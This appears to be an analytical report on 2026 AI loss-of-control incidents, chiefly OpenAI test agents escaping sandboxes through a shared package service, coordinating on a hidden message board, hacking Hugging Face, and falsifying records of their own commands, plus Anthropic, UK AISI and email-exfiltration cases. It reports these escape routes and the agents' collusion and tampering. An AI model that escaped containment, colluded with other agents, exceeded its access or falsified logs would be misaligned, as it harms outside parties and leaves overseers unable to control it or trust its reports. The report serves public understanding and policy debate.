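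Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the break-in and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), focuses on what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the agents got out of the test

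In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its released models from hacking, to measure everything the models could do. For safety, it ran each agent in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

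Agents had been misusing this service since May. In one training run, an agent couldn't reach a protein database it needed, so it left a note in the service to ask whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams saw part of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the alarm to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.

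In early July, the agents crashed the service by overloading it. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the agents' message board was.

The next day, agents found a new way to leave each other messages and a new way onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had joined the new message board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software and used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. They had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one of the company's machines.

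The damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

### Why the agents attacked

Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, because the weakness the agent was supposed to use didn't give it a way in. Within hours, the agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the correct flags. They could have passed by submitting them, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI had never set up a scorer to do.

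The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agents wanted the test's solutions, and Stuart Russell told the story in much the same way, as a theft of exam answers. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence about motive, because they could read the written reasoning from about 1,300 runs. (That reasoning shows what the agents were working towards, without settling whether a machine can want anything.)

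In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and those that found the message board were usually already looking for a way around an impossible task. The figure therefore doesn't show that 90 per cent of all OpenAI's agents would attack another company if they could.

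Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the runs that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and the reasoning that the investigators saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But the same records could also have fooled a person who relied on them.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company also set the scope of their work and could remove confidential material. The scope excluded the question an official would most like answered, which is whether the attacking agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

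### Twelve days to find out, and nine more to finish

OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. Agents had got back onto the internet 12 days earlier, after the early-July repair.

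Within hours of OpenAI learning of the attacks, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI stopped the test that day. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had also used keys left behind by earlier agents to become administrators again.

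This was a loss of control by the UN panel's definition, because for those 12 days nobody could reliably constrain the agents. It was not one in the strict sense, because people recovered without unbearable losses. The agents also never continued after an order from OpenAI to stop. For most of that time, nobody with the authority to stop them understood what they were doing. The closest thing to a failed attempt at containment was the repair in early July, which agents got around within days.

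### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected models under test to the internet, according to Hindustan Times. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then stopped. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Meta reported in early August that one of its models had found ways around another company's security, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

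During a hacking evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, according to Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but the project's maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' filters were off, so the 8 per cent rate is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The institute found no resulting harm outside the test.

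CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that OpenAI disclosed the access in September. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging, among other incidents, some that involved Australian government websites. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the lawsuit also alleges that agents accessed a foreign government's databases containing health information.

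On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed an incident from a training run on 17 October. An agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the system replaced its working history with a summary, a routine step to save space. Although the summary was accurate, the agent started looking for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned, and ended up writing scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, notes that the scripts never ran and that automated monitoring found them.

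| Event | What the agents did without authorisation | How people noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Broke into Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder; OpenAI made the connection 12 days after agents regained internet access | Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI shut down the last known version on 29 July |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Acted on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs | Unusual data transfers | The institute stopped the runs within an hour of noticing |
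| OpenAI, 20 September | Reached an outside chatbot | Monitoring detected it within minutes, according to California | The run continued for two hours before staff intervened, according to California |
| OpenAI, 17 October | Wrote scripts to copy email secretly | Automated monitoring | The scripts never ran |

Detection seems to have improved after July, but the September case shows that a fast alarm may achieve little if the system doesn't stop by itself and no person is ready to stop it.

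Counts of incidents vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The daily rate was slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. METR had documented 44 incidents altogether when it called for independent investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They were presumably counting different things. The think tank tracks reported incidents, so its figure could have risen partly because journalists and users were paying more attention after July.

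### Which parts of a severe scenario have now happened

In the July attack, AI agents broke into systems, coordinated in large numbers and tampered with records. This is the best real-world evidence so far that AI agents can combine several dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that AI systems could not yet do this outside the laboratory, and that judgement now needs revising.

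The attack also showed that AI agents can have the opportunity to act without authorisation. The agents had shared credentials, a service that connected them and a route to the internet, at one of the companies best placed to know the danger. Officials now have evidence that a developer can sound careful and still leave such a gap.

The evidence on propensity is more mixed. The agents sought access and hid their actions to get a better test score, much as theorists expect of a system with almost any goal. The same theory predicts that a system will try to avoid being switched off, but these agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Many took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the group. However, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared project could be harder to stop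 than a single agent.

Other parts of a severe scenario did not happen. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, and an agent stopped working when its run ended. Anthropic warned on 12 October that AI might be only months away from copying itself across the internet in a way nobody could stop, according to ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*. The warning implies that this had not happened yet. Nothing in the incidents suggests that an agent could keep power stations running without people, one of RAND's four requirements for extinction. Nor did any of them test whether people could regain control from a system that had prepared for a shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reported that an unnamed startup's "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, but without more details it is hard to tell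 whether the agent resisted or the switch was faulty.

Evidence about one link changes the overall probability less than people might expect after a dramatic event. In the earlier example, each of the four links had an even chance, so the chance of all four was one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If an official raises the figure for opportunity to 90 per cent and leaves the others alone, the total rises to about 11 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about the other three links.

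### "Rogue" or "misconfigured"

Russell considers the July attack a significant loss of control and thinks similar events could easily occur in financial markets. Others object that agents don't go rogue, and that the developers built bad tests and specified the tasks poorly.

Plenty of evidence supports the second view. OpenAI had turned off its filters, set impossible tasks, let the sandboxes share a service and used a model it had trained to be highly persistent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames gaps in monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says the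 safeguards on its released products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case fits this explanation especially well, because the model had been given a target to attack and found a real company with a similar name.

Russell's side can point to what happened when those conditions changed. Agents got out again in July after OpenAI had repaired the service, and in September after it had strengthened its security. On 9 October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company said the effects were minimal, but several of the actions had happened during regular use rather than in a test. The October email scripts are also hard to blame on an impossible task, since the agent only had to write about health and fitness.

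OpenAI suspects that those scripts were connected to training its models to resist "prompt injections", hidden instructions that outsiders plant in what a model reads, but says it is uncertain. If the suspicion is right, people still caused the problem, but in training rather than in the test. The term "poor specification" could cover that too, but it would then cover almost any misaligned system, since people choose how to train all of them. The researchers' training also produced the wrong behaviour in the earlier example of the agent that ignored the moved coin.

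Finding a human mistake therefore doesn't rule out a loss of control, because the mistake may have caused it. OpenAI doesn't blame only its test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company found a failure of alignment as much as of security. Part of the dispute is about the word "rogue", which suggests malice to some people. If it means only that an agent acted beyond what its operators authorised, both sides could accept it.

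The remaining disagreement is whether the test or the model's training was mostly to blame. Better sandboxes and faster responders would solve most of the problem if it was the test, but if it was the training, the same tendencies will appear wherever companies use the models. Researchers could investigate this by running the same model on solvable tasks, with and without a shared message board, and counting how often it tries to escape the sandbox. Anthropic's cases from ordinary use suggest that it would try at least occasionally.

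Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took a more urgent view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and saying it might be the last. Whether it is the last depends on how quickly agents improve, which the investigators didn't examine.

### What officials did

President Trump's position changed little. In mid-September, he played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, though he acknowledged that some regulation was necessary. Later that month, he said the United States would not slow AI development. On 29 September, he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Tom's Hardware describes it as a promise to "self-police".

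This doesn't show that Trump dismissed the danger, because a president could believe that agents might escape and still refuse to slow the industry for fear of losing to China or damaging the economy. A voluntary accord is equally hard to interpret, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing one.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He had already introduced a bill on loss of control in 2025, so the inquiry shows continued interest more than a change of mind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a law requiring a kill switch for advanced AI. Some Democratic proposals would go further by banning superintelligence or pausing the development of advanced AI. But Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that company executives thought regulation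 had no chance of passing at the time.

Other governments mostly issued statements. Chinese leader Xi Jinping warned in July that AI must not evade human control. In September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council the same month. India's central bank went further and published draft guidance that would require banks to be able to override or deactivate their AI models. But it did so on 24 June, three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the July attack, so it can't have been responding to that attack.

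In late September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which may be the clearest sign that officials took the scenario seriously. Players in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency had wanted something similar. Such a channel is useful mainly if a government thinks it might have to tell a rival that an attack was an accident. But it is also easy to set up, and the two countries could use it for attacks by criminals as well as by rogue agents.

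California took the most forceful action. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September and received a 14-page letter about events already public, according to Infobae. He sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, officials who relied on OpenAI's public statements knew about only about a third of the cases.

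In its complaint, California also disputes how much OpenAI changed its behaviour. On 25 September, the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The state alleges that the pause lasted five days.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's unfair-competition law. He has to show that its safeguards were inadequate and exposed others to harm, but he doesn't need to persuade a judge that AI could permanently escape human control. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, so a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that all major developers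 share.

The lawsuit came after the November midterm elections, but the investigation had started before them, so the election results don't explain it. The new members of Congress don't take their seats until January 2027, and whether the election changed federal policy won't be clear for some time.

Overall, officials have talked about the danger more than they have changed policy. Their private beliefs may have changed a lot or not at all. Harder decisions, such as a regulator delaying a popular product, would be better evidence of what they believe.

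### Companies' plans for a larger incident

In October, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. A swarm of rogue agents could cause it, or a criminal using a model that anyone can obtain.

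The companies' planning, as Curi describes it, is mostly about what Washington would do after an attack, whereas RAND's players tried to work out how to stop one. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterms and try to shut down AI quickly, but would find it hard because so much of the economy depended on AI investment and so many models were already free to download. Executives were already trying to educate members of Congress, to influence the laws that politicians would turn to in a crisis. The companies may have separate plans for the technical emergency. OpenAI said only that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

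Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that without stronger safeguards, a swarm of agents could seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. The insiders' forecast will be fairly easy to check if they agree on what counts as a major event, but Amodei's warning will be harder to check because, if nothing happens, he can say that the safeguards worked.

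The people giving these warnings also have a lot of money at stake. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted in June that both companies were renewing their safety appeals just as they filed to sell shares to the public. By September, Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). A company that warns its product could take over the internet is also claiming that the product is extremely powerful. And a company that helps write the rules may get rules that it can meet but its smaller competitors can't.

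Officials had complained about such warnings before the summer. In March, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identified a deeper problem for the companies, since anyone who hears them describe a catastrophic risk will ask why they are racing to build the technology behind it.

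A warning can be true even if it serves a company's commercial interests, and those interests don't always favour alarm. Anthropic's share prospectus lists existential risks to humanity, but companies have a legal reason to tell investors about anything that might go wrong. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his estimate is right.

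An official can also treat a company's forecasts differently from its admissions. OpenAI gains little from reporting that its staff let a test continue after an alarm, and California may now use such facts against it in court. If its disclosures are biased, they are more likely to leave out facts than to exaggerate them. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations study its internal models and monitoring. But it can still withhold material on security or commercial grounds, and Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.
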